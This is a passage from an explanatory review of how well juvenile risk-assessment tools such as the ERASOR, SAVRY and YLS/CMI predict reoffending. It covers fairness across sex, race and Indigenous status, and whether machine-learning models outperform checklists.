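The ERASOR predicted sexual reoffending significantly better than the other two tools, and the psychologists' judged risk level predicted it better than the sum of the items. On its own, this result supports structured professional judgement, but the psychologists agreed poorly on the ERASOR, with ICCs well below the 0.70 that Vincent and colleagues require. Chu and colleagues suggest that this was because the raters were less used to the ERASOR, which the service had introduced more recently. Poor agreement means that a boy's rating depends partly on who reads his file, so the high AUC may be hard to reproduce with other raters.

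In the Singapore study, most of the ERASOR's predictive accuracy came from its section on past sexual assaults, which had an AUC of 0.81, while the psychosocial, family and treatment sections were close to chance. Across the eight studies that Viljoen and colleagues pooled, the average AUC for the sexual assault section was only 0.58. The Singapore study is therefore good evidence that the choice of tool can matter for a particular group of boys, but it does little to show that the ERASOR is the best choice everywhere.

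### Newer tools and protective factors

No research on the PROFESOR, Worling's later tool, had been published when Jung and Thomas reviewed the field in November 2022. Worling told them that a large American study of its reliability and validity was under way. A high AUC would count in its favour, but because the PROFESOR is a guide to treatment and not a forecast, researchers would also need to show that assessors agree on the ratings and that boys whose ratings improve go on to do better.

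The PROFESOR covers protective factors as fully as risk factors, but studies disagree on whether protective factors help predict sexual reoffending. Rich describes one study in which adding them improved prediction, except among boys with a history of violence, and others in which they made no measurable difference. The DASH-13, a separate checklist of strengths, did not predict which boys would stop offending.

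Some other tools have impressive figures from very small or very short studies. The AIM2, a British assessment framework, had AUCs of 0.98 for its scale of concerns and 0.94 for its scale of strengths, but only seven of the 70 boys reoffended. Its successor, the AIM3, had no published research as of 2022. The MEGA, which covers ages 4 to 19, had an AUC of 0.71 for adolescents in a six-month study by its developer. In a later comparison cited by Jung and Thomas, the MEGA had an AUC of 0.67 and the JSORRAT-II had one of 0.57, but the intervals were wide enough (0.52 to 0.82 and 0.43 to 0.72) that either tool could have been better.

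### Why two reviews of similar evidence disagree

Viljoen and colleagues conclude that their results support using all four tools to assess the risk of sexual reoffending. Rich, whose review includes their meta-analysis, concludes that the J-SOAP-II, the ERASOR and the JSORRAT-II have not been shown to predict sexual reoffending accurately. He calls the ERASOR promising but considers none of the three empirically validated.

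Part of the disagreement is about how to label a given AUC. Viljoen and colleagues describe AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67 as moderate, following a convention common in research on offending. Rich uses a scale from general statistics on which 0.65 to 0.70 is "weak-mild" and anything lower has little practical meaning. There is no agreed standard. In medicine, reviewers of a risk score for heart valve surgery considered its AUCs of 0.72 to 0.73 low.

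The two reviews also treat inconsistent results differently. A meta-analysis averages them, and if the average is clearly above chance, the tool has some predictive value. Rich objects that an average hides differences between studies, and he expects a validated tool to perform well repeatedly when independent researchers test it. That requirement is sensible for a court, which needs to know how the tool will work with its own cases. But small studies will produce some poor results even for a tool that works. For example, the J-SOAP-II's AUC of 0.51 in Singapore has a confidence interval that reaches 0.69, so it is compatible with the pooled average of 0.67.

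Rich's objection is strongest for the J-SOAP-II and the JSORRAT-II, whose AUCs varied more than chance would explain. The variation was not statistically significant for the ERASOR and the Static-99. Rich also wrongly treats an AUC of 0.64 as the threshold for statistical significance. No fixed threshold exists because significance also depends on sample size, so an AUC of 0.60 from a large study can be significant when one of 0.70 from a small study is not.

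The two reviews also judge the tools by different standards. Viljoen and colleagues ask whether a tool predicts better than unstructured opinion, a single risk factor or a general instrument, and find that on average it does. Rich asks whether a tool is accurate enough to trust in a legal decision about one boy. He accepts that unaided judgement is unreliable, and sees the tools' main value in planning treatment and supervision. Both conclusions can be true, because a tool can predict better than unaided judgement and still be wrong about most of the boys it labels high risk.

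### Decisions that demand too much of a score

Viljoen and colleagues have doubts about using the tools for preventive detention and lifetime registration. The same doubts apply to civil commitment, in which a court confines a person it considers sexually dangerous, often after his sentence has ended.

The developers of New Jersey's Juvenile Risk Assessment Scale followed 231 boys for an average of eight and a half years. Most of the boys rated high risk had no recorded new sexual offence. According to Rich, 25% of them reoffended sexually, only slightly more than the 19% of boys rated moderate risk. Jung and Thomas cite two other publications in which the scale did not significantly predict sexual reoffending.

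Lifetime registration raises a further difficulty because it requires predicting what a boy will do as an adult. Even in the Utah sample that the developers used to build the JSORRAT-II, the AUC dropped from 0.89 for offences before age 18 to 0.64 for later offences. The developers suggested that different risk factors may matter in adulthood.

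## Whether scores are equally accurate across sex, race and Indigenous status

An AUC for a whole sample can hide differences between groups. If most of the young people in a study are white boys, a tool can have an acceptable overall AUC even if it ranks girls or Indigenous young people badly. Studies that compare groups mostly find that the tools rank people about equally well in each. They find larger differences between groups in how often young people with the same risk label reoffend. Nearly all of these studies measure reoffending by arrests, charges or convictions, which depend on policing as well as on young people's behaviour.

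### Three meanings of equal accuracy

Equal accuracy can mean that the tool ranks young people by risk equally well in each group, as measured by the AUC. It can mean that young people with the same risk rating reoffend at the same rate in each group. It can also mean that error rates are equal, so that the tool wrongly rates the same share of non-reoffenders as high risk in each group and misses the same share of reoffenders.

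Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that a label cannot generally have both the same meaning and equal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. The reason is arithmetic. If b is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, only the first term on the right differs, so the tool must wrongly label a different share of non-reoffenders in each group. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 young people. In every row, the tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders.

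| | Base rate | Labelled high risk | Of these, reoffend | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, group A | 50% | 500 | 300 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Same meaning, group B | 25% | 250 | 150 (60%) | 100 of 750 (13%) |
| Same error rates, group A | 50% | 450 | 300 (67%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Same error rates, group B | 25% | 375 | 150 (40%) | 225 of 750 (30%) |

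In the top two rows, the high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, but a non-reoffender in group A is three times as likely to get it as one in group B. In the bottom two rows, the error rates are equal, but the label is right 67% of the time in group A and only 40% of the time in group B. A useful tool can have both equal error rates and an equally accurate high-risk label only if the groups have the same base rate or the label is never wrong.

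Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool for adults. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both statements were true. In those data 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating that corresponded to the same reoffending rate in both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

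Statistics alone cannot determine which kind of equality a court should want, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept. The choice depends largely on how the high-risk label is used. The share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk matters a great deal when the label sends a boy to a locked facility, but an agency may worry more about missing reoffenders when the label leads to a place on a treatment programme.

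### Girls and boys

In pooled studies, juvenile risk tools have generally ranked girls by risk about as accurately as boys. Critics had suspected that the tools would work less well for girls and exaggerate their risk, because developers built and tested most of them on samples made up mainly of boys. A 2008 meta-analysis of 20 samples found that the tools were, if anything, slightly more accurate for girls, except in samples where nearly 70% reoffended, as can happen in residential facilities for high-risk youth. Pusch and Reisig (2018), in *Gender and Risk Assessment in Juvenile Offenders*, pooled studies of the YLS/CMI separately for each sex and found that it worked about equally well for both, largely regardless of the type of reoffending or the place.

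Results from single studies are less consistent. Jung and Thomas cite one of the revised YLS/CMI in which the AUC was 0.62 for boys (interval 0.59 to 0.65) and 0.57 for girls (0.51 to 0.62). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance, but 0.57 is a weak result for either sex.

A tool can rank risk equally well within each sex, with the same AUC for both, and still overstate girls' risk if they reoffend less often than boys with the same score. Washington State's pre-screen adds one point for being male. This doesn't change the ranking within each sex, but it moves some boys into a higher risk level than girls with otherwise identical answers. If boys with those answers reoffend more often, the extra point makes the reoffending rates at each risk level more similar for boys and girls.

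According to the 2008 meta-analysis, girls and boys at the same risk level probably need different services. A score that predicts equally well for both is therefore not enough to plan their treatment.

### Black and white young people

On average, the tools also rank Black youths by risk about as accurately as white youths. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) describes a 2018 review by Campbell and Miller of 54 validation studies of juvenile tools. Only 24 of the studies had tested for differences by race or ethnicity, and in those the tools predicted reoffending similarly across groups. Jung and Thomas report the same for the revised YLS/CMI. Its AUC was 0.66 for white youths and 0.63 for African American youths, but the difference was not significant.

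Campbell, Papp and colleagues (2018), however, found in *Risk Assessment and Juvenile Justice* that the link between YLS/CMI scores and reoffending differed significantly between Black and white youths, and that the difference was larger among boys. This suggests that a score may not mean the same for both groups, which an agency could easily miss if it compared only AUCs.

Ratings on individual items can also differ by race. Cohn, Perrault and colleagues (2024), in *The structured assessment of violence risk in youth demonstrates measurement invariance*, examined the SAVRY ratings that probation officers in several American states had given 687 Black and 361 white youths. They tested whether officers required the same underlying level of risk in both groups before raising a rating from low to moderate or from moderate to high. Officers did so for every item except community disorganisation,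 which describes a young person's neighbourhood. The question remains unsettled, because a different kind of analysis, of 868 young people, found six SAVRY items that worked inconsistently across white, Black and Hispanic youths.

The SAVRY's neighbourhood item, community disorganisation, may matter more than its place among 24 risk items suggests. Vincent, Munoz and Perrault (2021), in *Probation Officer Assessments of Risk When the Youth Look Different*, analysed SAVRY assessments of 1,308 young people by 137 officers in five states. Community disorganisation was the item most strongly associated with the officers' final judgement of risk, ahead of anger, poor compliance and past violence. Cohn and colleagues suggest dropping the item or giving it less weight when assessors decide the risk level.

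The five-state research mainly tested whether officers rate young people of their own race differently. On average they did not, and their ratings predicted reoffending over about a year equally well whether or not officer and youth shared a race. When youths scored high on certain items, including community disorganisation and low empathy, officers judged those of their own race slightly more harshly overall. These results are evidence against one form of assessor bias, but they do not show that a "high" rating means the same for Black and white youths, because officers of either race could overestimate the same group's risk.

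There is much less evidence on race for sexual reoffending. Thorne and Fix used factor analysis to test whether the J-SOAP-II's items group together into its four scales. If the items on a scale measure one thing, a boy who scores high on one should usually score high on the others. The four-scale grouping fitted poorly for 462 white boys and, on most measures, slightly worse for 411 Black boys. On an index where a good fit is above 0.95, the results were 0.79 for white boys and 0.75 for Black boys. The antisocial behaviour and community stability scales were almost impossible to tell apart (a correlation of 0.97 in the whole sample), so a boy may in effect get points for the same problem twice.

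Black boys scored lower than white boys on the sexual drive scale, at 2.5 points against 3.3, but higher on the other three scales. Their average total was higher, so a clinician who reads only the totals would miss their lower score on the scale most directly concerned with sexual offending. Because Thorne and Fix had no data on later offences, their study cannot show whether the higher totals reflected a higher risk or whether the J-SOAP-II predicts less well for Black boys.

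### Indigenous young people

Indigenous youths make up about 8% of young people in Canada but accounted for 48% of youth custody admissions in 2017/2018. In *Predictive Validity of the SAVRY With Indigenous and Caucasian Female and Male Adolescents*, Muir, Viljoen and colleagues (2020) tested the SAVRY on 744 young people in one province, using scores from their own probation officers. They followed the young people for about two years and counted new charges. The table shows results for violent offences. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and treat a moderate rating as "not high".

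| Group | New violent charge | AUC, judged level | High ratings followed by a violent charge | Youths without a violent charge who had a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous girls (80) | 25% | 0.76 | 16 of 31 (52%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| White girls (88) | 13% | 0.65 | 5 of 18 (28%) | 13 of 77 (17%) |
| Indigenous boys (219) | 29% | 0.68 | 31 of 61 (51%) | 30 of 156 (19%) |
| White boys (357) | 17% | 0.66 | 24 of 73 (33%) | 49 of 298 (16%) |

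None of the differences in AUC was significant. The AUC of 0.65 for white girls was also not significantly better than chance, because only 11 of them had a new violent charge. A high rating was clearly more likely to be correct for Indigenous youths, as expected when a group's base rate is higher.

Muir and colleagues expected more false positives among Indigenous youths than among white youths but reported fewer. They defined the false positive rate as the share of high ratings that proved wrong, which was about half for Indigenous youths and more than two-thirds for white youths. The last column uses the other definition, the share of youths without a new violent charge who had received a high rating. By that definition, the rate for girls and boys together was higher among Indigenous youths (21%) than among white youths (17%), although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. A "false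 positive rate" quoted from this research is therefore ambiguous unless the definition is given.

Low ratings did not mean the same thing for Indigenous and white boys either. Among boys whom officers rated low risk for violence, 43% of the Indigenous boys and 22% of the white boys were later charged with any offence. The officers were rating the risk of violence, so counting charges of every kind is not an entirely fair test. For violent charges alone, the gap was smaller (15% and 9%) and not significant.

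A newer study of the YLS/CMI, *Comparing predictive validity of Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory scores* (2025), found similarly mixed results. It matched Indigenous and other young people on probation in Ontario, 400 in all, on key background characteristics. Within three years, 70% of the Indigenous youths and 46% of the others reoffended. The AUCs did not differ, but the tool underestimated reoffending by Indigenous youths whom it rated low risk. Only 28% of the Indigenous youths who did not reoffend had been rated low risk.

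The Ontario study also calculated a "cross-AUC", which compares reoffenders in one group with non-reoffenders in the other, whereas ordinary AUCs compare people only within a group. The tool did no better than chance at distinguishing Indigenous non-reoffenders from non-Indigenous reoffenders. If a residential programme used a single list of scores to choose whom to confine, an Indigenous boy who would not reoffend would have about an even chance of ranking above a non-Indigenous boy who would.

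Pooled research supports, with reservations, the finding that the tools rank Indigenous and non-Indigenous people by risk with similar accuracy. *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons*, a meta-analysis published in December 2025, combined 45 studies of 86,409 people. It covered the SAVRY, the Psychopathy Checklist scales and the Level of Service scales, which include the YLS/CMI. The median correlation with reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for the white-majority comparison groups. These medians combine adolescents with adults, and results were not always consistent across age groups, so they are weaker evidence about juveniles than the sample size suggests. The meta-analysis also found some evidence that Level of Service total scores predict reoffending less well for Indigenous people.

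An earlier synthesis, *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024), reviewed 91 studies of 22 tools. Most of the tools predicted moderately well, but there were often significant differences between groups, particularly for tools built on static factors. The youth versions of the Level of Service scales were among the tools with the strongest prediction and the smallest differences between groups, which is in tension with the later finding about the same family of tools.

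Older studies of Indigenous youths add little because their samples were so small. Muir and colleagues describe an Australian study by Shepherd, Luebbers and colleagues, *The Utility of the SAVRY Across Ethnicity in Australian Young Offenders*, which included 32 Indigenous young men in detention. The SAVRY total had an AUC of 0.81 for general reoffending, but this was not statistically significant.

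Before their study, Muir and colleagues consulted 26 professionals who worked with Indigenous youths, 20 of whom were Indigenous. Most thought the SAVRY could be useful, but 73% felt that it records the extent of a risk factor but not its cause. For example, a girl may have little commitment to school because Canada took her grandparents from their families and forced them into residential schools. Her low commitment may still predict reoffending, but an assessor who knows the reason for it would plan different help. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada faulted the federal prison service for using tools it had not sufficiently validated for Indigenous people.

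Scores can also understate risk. Li, Viljoen and colleagues (2020) compared SAVRY ratings of 573 Asian Canadian and white Canadian youths. According to Palo Alto University's summary, officers rated the Asian Canadian youths as lower risk, but these youths were not significantly less likely to reoffend. Officers may have underestimated the risk for some of them, but the study included only 128 Asian Canadians, too few to rule out a real difference in reoffending.

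### Groups with little evidence

Clinicians have very little research to draw on when they assess a girl who has committed a sexual offence. The J-SOAP-II and the JSORRAT-II are for boys, and nearly all the research on predicting sexual reoffending concerns boys. A clinician who scored a girl on one of these tools would be assuming that boys' risk factors and reoffending rates apply to her.

Most court tools start at about age 12. Younger children have had less time to build up a record, so a low score on past offences is weaker evidence of low risk. The developers' study of the NIRVANA in Florida included many children under 12, but its outcome was arrests of any kind.

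A tool may count a young person's intellectual disability, or its effects, as risk. The JSORRAT-II gives points for a history of special education. On tools that rate remorse or insight, a boy who struggles to put his thoughts into words could appear to lack both. The nearest evidence comes from a study of 100 young people, half of whom had fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, a condition caused by exposure to alcohol before birth that can impair learning and self-control. The study found preliminary support for both the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI over one year, and those with the disorder received higher ratings. But many people with the disorder do not have an intellectual disability, and 50 cases are too few to establish what a given score means.

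### When arrests are both the evidence and the outcome

When a tool counts past arrests and is tested against future arrests, policing affects both the score and the outcome used to check it. Lawson and colleagues note that Black people in the United States are more likely than white people to come into contact with police and to be arrested. Vincent, Munoz and Perrault cite a juvenile court referral rate more than three times as high for African American youths as for white youths. Some of that gap may reflect differences in offending, but any part that reflects policing raises both African American youths' scores and their recorded reoffending rate.

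The next table shows how a tool can then look accurate. It compares two invented groups of 1,000 young people who behave identically, with 300 in each committing a new offence. Police catch two out of three reoffenders in group A but one out of three in group B, whatever their scores. Police also recorded more of group A's earlier offences, so more of that group scores high.

| | Group A | Group B |
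|---|---|---|
| Commit a new offence | 300 | 300 |
| Have a new offence on record | 200 | 100 |
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
| High-risk group, new offence on record | 180 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Everyone else, new offence on record | 20 of 400 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| High-risk group, actually reoffend | 270 (45%) | 180 (90%) |

Group A has three times as many high-risk ratings as group B for the same behaviour, and people rated high-risk in group B actually reoffend twice as much as those rated high-risk in group A. A researcher who had only the official records would conclude that each rating meant exactly the same in both groups, and a larger sample of those records would not reveal the problem.

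Closer supervision can add to the effect, and Muir and colleagues suggest that officers may watch Indigenous youths more closely because they see them as higher risk. Butcher and Kretschmar, writing for JJIE, a juvenile justice news site, note that young people under more intensive probation generally fail it more often. In their sample of youths with behavioural health problems, a significantly larger share of Black than white youths were rated high risk. They suspect that items such as school suspension and gang association contribute to the difference, but they do not regard the finding as conclusive.

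A higher average score for one group does not prove that a tool is biased. Lawson and colleagues explain that an unbiased tool will also give a group higher scores if its members are more likely to reoffend. Heavy policing could even lower the average risk of the Black youths who reach court, because if police arrest Black youths with less cause, more of those in court will pose little risk.

Asking young people what they have done could partly avoid the problem, but self-reports have their own weaknesses. Researchers studying one self-report measure for serious juvenile offenders advised caution in comparing Black boys with white boys, or girls with boys.

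Defenders of the tools reply that judges who decide without a tool see the same arrests and suspensions in the file, and may give them more weight than any formula would. Nobody can check how much weight, because judges do not write it down and may not know. A tool's items and ratings are written down, which allowed Cohn and colleagues to single out community disorganisation and propose a remedy.

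This is a good reason to prefer a tool that outsiders can examine over an opinion that they cannot. The reason is weaker when a company keeps its scoring rules private or an agency never compares results by group. Openness also doesn't help with the problem in the last table, because a test that relies on arrests cannot detect bias in the arrests. Vincent, Munoz and Perrault recommend using only tools that researchers have validated by race and that do not take all their risk factors from official records. They also recommend never basing a decision on the score alone.

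## Whether machine learning predicts better

The developers of most youth tools chose the items and set the points themselves. In machine learning, an algorithm sets how much each piece of information counts by fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes. In some studies, these models have predicted young people's reoffending slightly better than checklists have. The gain seems to come mostly from extra information or local data, since complex algorithms have seldom predicted better than simple ones.

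### How a learned model differs from a checklist

On the YLS/CMI every mark adds one point, whether it concerns past offences or leisure. A learned model starts without any points. Analysts supply the records of people whose later offending is already known, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Logistic regression, a method much older than the current interest in machine learning, does this with a formula:

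Probability of reoffending = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

Suppose x₁ is 1 for a young person with an earlier offence and x₂ is 1 for one with delinquent friends, and both are otherwise 0. With invented weights of −2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 12% with neither factor, 18% with only the earlier offence, 21% with only the friends and 45% with both. The last weight, b₃, is an interaction, an extra effect when two factors occur together. Without it, the probability with both factors would be 31%. A checklist that only adds up points cannot include this extra effect.

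In logistic regression, the analyst has to specify the interactions. A random forest finds them by combining the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions built from a random sample of the cases. A neural network passes the information through layers of weighted sums. These flexible methods are especially prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the development sample. Researchers therefore test a model on other cases. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the cases into ten parts, fit the model to nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until they have tested it on every part.

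The boundary between machine learning and actuarial tools is blurred. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the points on the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool for adults, appear to come from a logistic regression with the results rounded to whole numbers.

### The Catalan comparison with the SAVRY

The most detailed comparison of machine-learning models with a youth risk tool, the SAVRY, comes from Catalonia. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) started with all 4,753 young people who finished a juvenile sentence there in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. Near the end of the sentence, professionals had completed a SAVRY assessment for 855 of them, generally those with a higher risk of violence. The study counted young people as reoffending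 if they were rearrested by the end of 2015.

The researchers tried seven algorithms and three sets of information, using tenfold cross-validation with 50 random starting points. The table shows three of the algorithms. For comparison, the sum of the SAVRY's risk items had an AUC of 0.64, and the professional's rating of the risk level had an AUC of 0.66.

| Information used | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
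|---|---|---|---|
| SAVRY ratings, including the judged level | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Criminal history and demographics | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

When given only the SAVRY ratings, no algorithm predicted better than the professionals. Adding facts such as the number of earlier offences improved the predictions, and with those facts logistic regression did as well as the neural network. So the study is better evidence for including criminal history than for using a sophisticated algorithm. It also suggests that an agency could rank young people by risk as well as the SAVRY does, or slightly better, from records alone. The agency would not have to pay for a long interview, but it would learn little about what help each young person needs.

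The gain is also uncertain. The results hardly changed across the 50 repetitions, but every repetition used the same 855 people. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.70 in a group that size has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the SAVRY, because the outcome included non-violent offences.

Sex and nationality were among the most influential inputs in the logistic regression that used every variable. Some of its extra accuracy may therefore come from characteristics that few courts would accept as reasons for a higher score.

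Tolan and colleagues then compared errors between groups, using the cut-offs that gave the best balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Among people who did not reoffend, the learned models labelled foreigners high-risk almost twice as often as Spanish nationals. The sum of the SAVRY items produced much smaller differences, and foreigners averaged only about one point higher on it. The learned models also wrongly labelled young women high-risk less often than young men, but those that used criminal history and demographics were more likely to miss the women who did reoffend.

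Young people from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, were more likely than Spanish nationals to be wrongly labelled high risk by the sum of the SAVRY's item scores. The gap was larger in the professionals' own judgements.

Much of this follows from the groups' different reoffending rates. Chouldechova showed that when these rates differ, a tool whose risk label implies the same chance of reoffending in every group cannot also have equal error rates across groups. In the Catalan data, 40% of males and 20% of females reoffended. By origin, the rates were 32% for Spanish nationals, 46% for foreigners and 55% for those from the Maghreb. A model that predicts rearrest more accurately will pick up these differences, including any part that reflects stricter policing.

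Deleting nationality from the inputs does not prevent unequal results, because other inputs are correlated with nationality. Models fitted to the SAVRY ratings alone, without nationality, still produced unequal results for young people from the Maghreb. *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), a follow-up on the Catalan data, traced the unequal errors both to differences in reoffending rates between groups and to inputs linked with group membership. Correcting for either cause did not guarantee a fair result.

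### Learned models for sexual reoffending

In a conference proposal, Ozkan, Clipper and colleagues planned to test whether newer statistical methods predict sexual reoffending better than traditional ones. Random forests later fitted to the records of Florida's juvenile justice department predicted a new sexual offence within two years with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. The strongest predictor was the number of earlier sexual offences. The checklists in the meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues had average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67, so any advantage for the Florida models is small and may only reflect differences between the samples.

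A larger project allows a direct comparison with a simpler method. *Development and Validation of an Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool for Juveniles* (Kim, Duwe and colleagues, 2019) used records on 8,035 young people from five American states, almost half of them from Florida. Only 1,835 had all the information needed for a combined model, and 83 of those were rearrested for a sexual offence within two years. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest.

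| Method | AUC on the test cases |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with limits on the weights | 0.658 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.654 |
| Neural network | 0.604 |
| Boosted model | 0.601 |

The best machine learning model scored 0.004 higher than ordinary regression, in a test set with only about 28 reoffenders, and the two more complex methods did worse. These figures do not support Kim and colleagues' claim that machine learning "notably outperformed" traditional models throughout the project.

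Separate models for each state did better, with AUCs of 0.77 in Virginia, 0.78 in Florida and 0.81 in Oregon. These models used more information than the combined one and each had to fit only one state's population, so the choice of algorithm may have mattered little. The researchers also selected them as the best performers among many they tried, which tends to overstate how well a model predicts.

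The project's own simulations show how much chance can affect results when few people reoffend. The researchers randomly divided the multi-state data 1,000 times, and the AUC of one kind of regression ranged from about 0.5 to almost 0.75 depending on the division. Support vector machines, the method that had given the best results in Oregon and Pennsylvania, sometimes ranked people in reverse, with reoffenders scoring lower than the others.

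Machine learning also did not solve the problem of low base rates. Among the quarter of young people with the highest predicted risk, 6.5% were rearrested for a sexual offence within two years, compared with 5% of the whole sample. If a court had treated everyone in that quarter as dangerous, it would have been wrong about more than 90% of them.

### What newer reviews found

Research on predicting violence has grown quickly since then, but much of it is weak. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of complex models, mostly in adults. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The reviewers judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Only three tested a model on data from another place or period, and only eight reported calibration.

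Small samples were a major problem. The reviewers wanted at least 20 violent people in the data for every variable a complex model considers, because a model can easily overfit with fewer. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten per variable. With so few, an AUC close to 1 is more likely to be a sign of overfitting than of an ability to predict violence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that complex methods help most with data that contain intricate patterns, such as images, sound and text. Justice agencies usually supply a short list of facts, such as age, past offences and employment, and a weighted sum of these may already capture most of their predictive value.

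Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, used adult pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky to compare methods for predicting six types of crime, each over two periods. Complex models did not predict significantly better than models simple enough to print as a table or a set of graphs. Both kinds generally predicted better than the tools then in use, but models built on one state's data tended to do worse in the other. An agency may therefore gain more by fitting a simple model to its own recent cases than by buying a complex one.

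### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many sets of weights can predict about equally well, so a person's risk level may depend on which set an agency adopts. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens among adult prisoners in Catalonia. They used records of 17,542 releases to predict whether each person would return to prison for a new crime within five years.

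On people released in 2019, a complex model built from decision trees had a balanced accuracy of 71%, and a scoring system that gives each factor a whole number of points had 70%. The regression model that the prisons use reached 55%. It was fitted to far fewer cases, so more data probably explains much of the difference.

Singh and Castillo then produced 78 scoring systems with nearly equal accuracy. Two systems picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, even though their weights varied considerably. They could have disagreed much more often. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 could give conflicting predictions for 60 of them if they made their mistakes about different people.

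All 78 systems agreed about nearly 70% of the people. Each of the other 30% or so, mostly people with scores near the cut-off, was rated high risk by some systems but not by others. Two randomly chosen systems disagreed about these people roughly three times in ten. Singh and Castillo regard this as limited disagreement, which is reasonable for the prison population as a whole. It is less reassuring for a prisoner in the disputed group, whose label depends on which model was chosen, for reasons unrelated to him.

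Their remedy is to give each person the lowest score that any of the systems produces. Compared with ordinary scoring systems, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

These percentages may not apply to adolescents. Juvenile data sets are usually much smaller, and the variation that Kim and colleagues found suggests that models of sexual reoffending by young people could differ more in their predictions.

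### Whether the limit is the method or the data

The 78 systems mostly agreed because they were wrong about the same people, which suggests that the records lacked information that would have distinguished those people from others. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test with a similar result. The researchers used a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They tried to predict 484 facts about the children and their families when the children were 15, using more than 15,000 pieces of information collected between birth and age nine. They fitted up to 15,160 models for each fact.

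They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average. The median score across the outcomes was 0.03. A regression using only the most closely related fact did almost as well, with a median difference of 0.01.

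Outcomes close to delinquency were more predictable than most. For a scale of rule-breaking behaviour, R² was 0.17 with the best procedure and 0.11 when predicting from one fact. For having ever been suspended or expelled, the figures were 0.20 and 0.12. The best procedure still left at least four-fifths of the variation in both outcomes unexplained.

This is good evidence that applying more algorithms to the same facts improves predictions only slightly. It does not establish a limit on accuracy in youth justice, where forecasts often cover a year or two instead of six and assessors know about recent events. The analysis used only 2,121 families, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer methods, such as models already trained on many other tables of data. They also cite research in which a small survey that asked about people's intentions predicted births better than a large population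 register. Juvenile courts might likewise gain more from better information about a young person's present life than from thousands of extra case records.

The checklists mostly reduce written case notes to a few ratings. Five of the studies that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed used software to make predictions from the text of police reports or medical records. Language models could process a young person's entire file, but their forecasts would still need to be tested against later offences, as with any other tool.

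### Use in youth justice

There is no documented case of a youth justice service using one of the newer kinds of model, or a language model, to score the risk of reoffending. The evidence for this is a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found only one such system in use anywhere in criminal justice, a random forest that helped Pennsylvania's parole board with adult cases. Their search was not exhaustive and focused on the United States, so they could have missed a local youth programme.

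How many tools count as machine learning also depends on the definition. Singh and Castillo describe the Catalan prison system's logistic regression as machine learning, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class similar tools as traditional statistics. The closest youth equivalent is a prototype that Kim and colleagues put online, which turns a practitioner's answers into a probability of sexual reoffending. They based it on their weaker multi-state model because that model's questions suited more places, and they warned agencies not to adopt it widely without adjusting it to local cases.

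## What happens when professionals use the scores

A court that ignores risk scores must still predict whether a young person can safely go home, using unaided judgement. The accuracy of any tool, whether a checklist or a learned model, therefore matters mainly in comparison with that judgement. How people use the result also matters, because assessors change some risk levels, judges interpret them in their own way, and agencies do not always provide the recommended treatment.

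### Tools compared with unaided judgement

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 169 effect sizes from 31 studies that had tested both the tools and unaided judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending significantly better than unaided judgement did. This advantage held after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies, and across different populations, settings and measures of reoffending.

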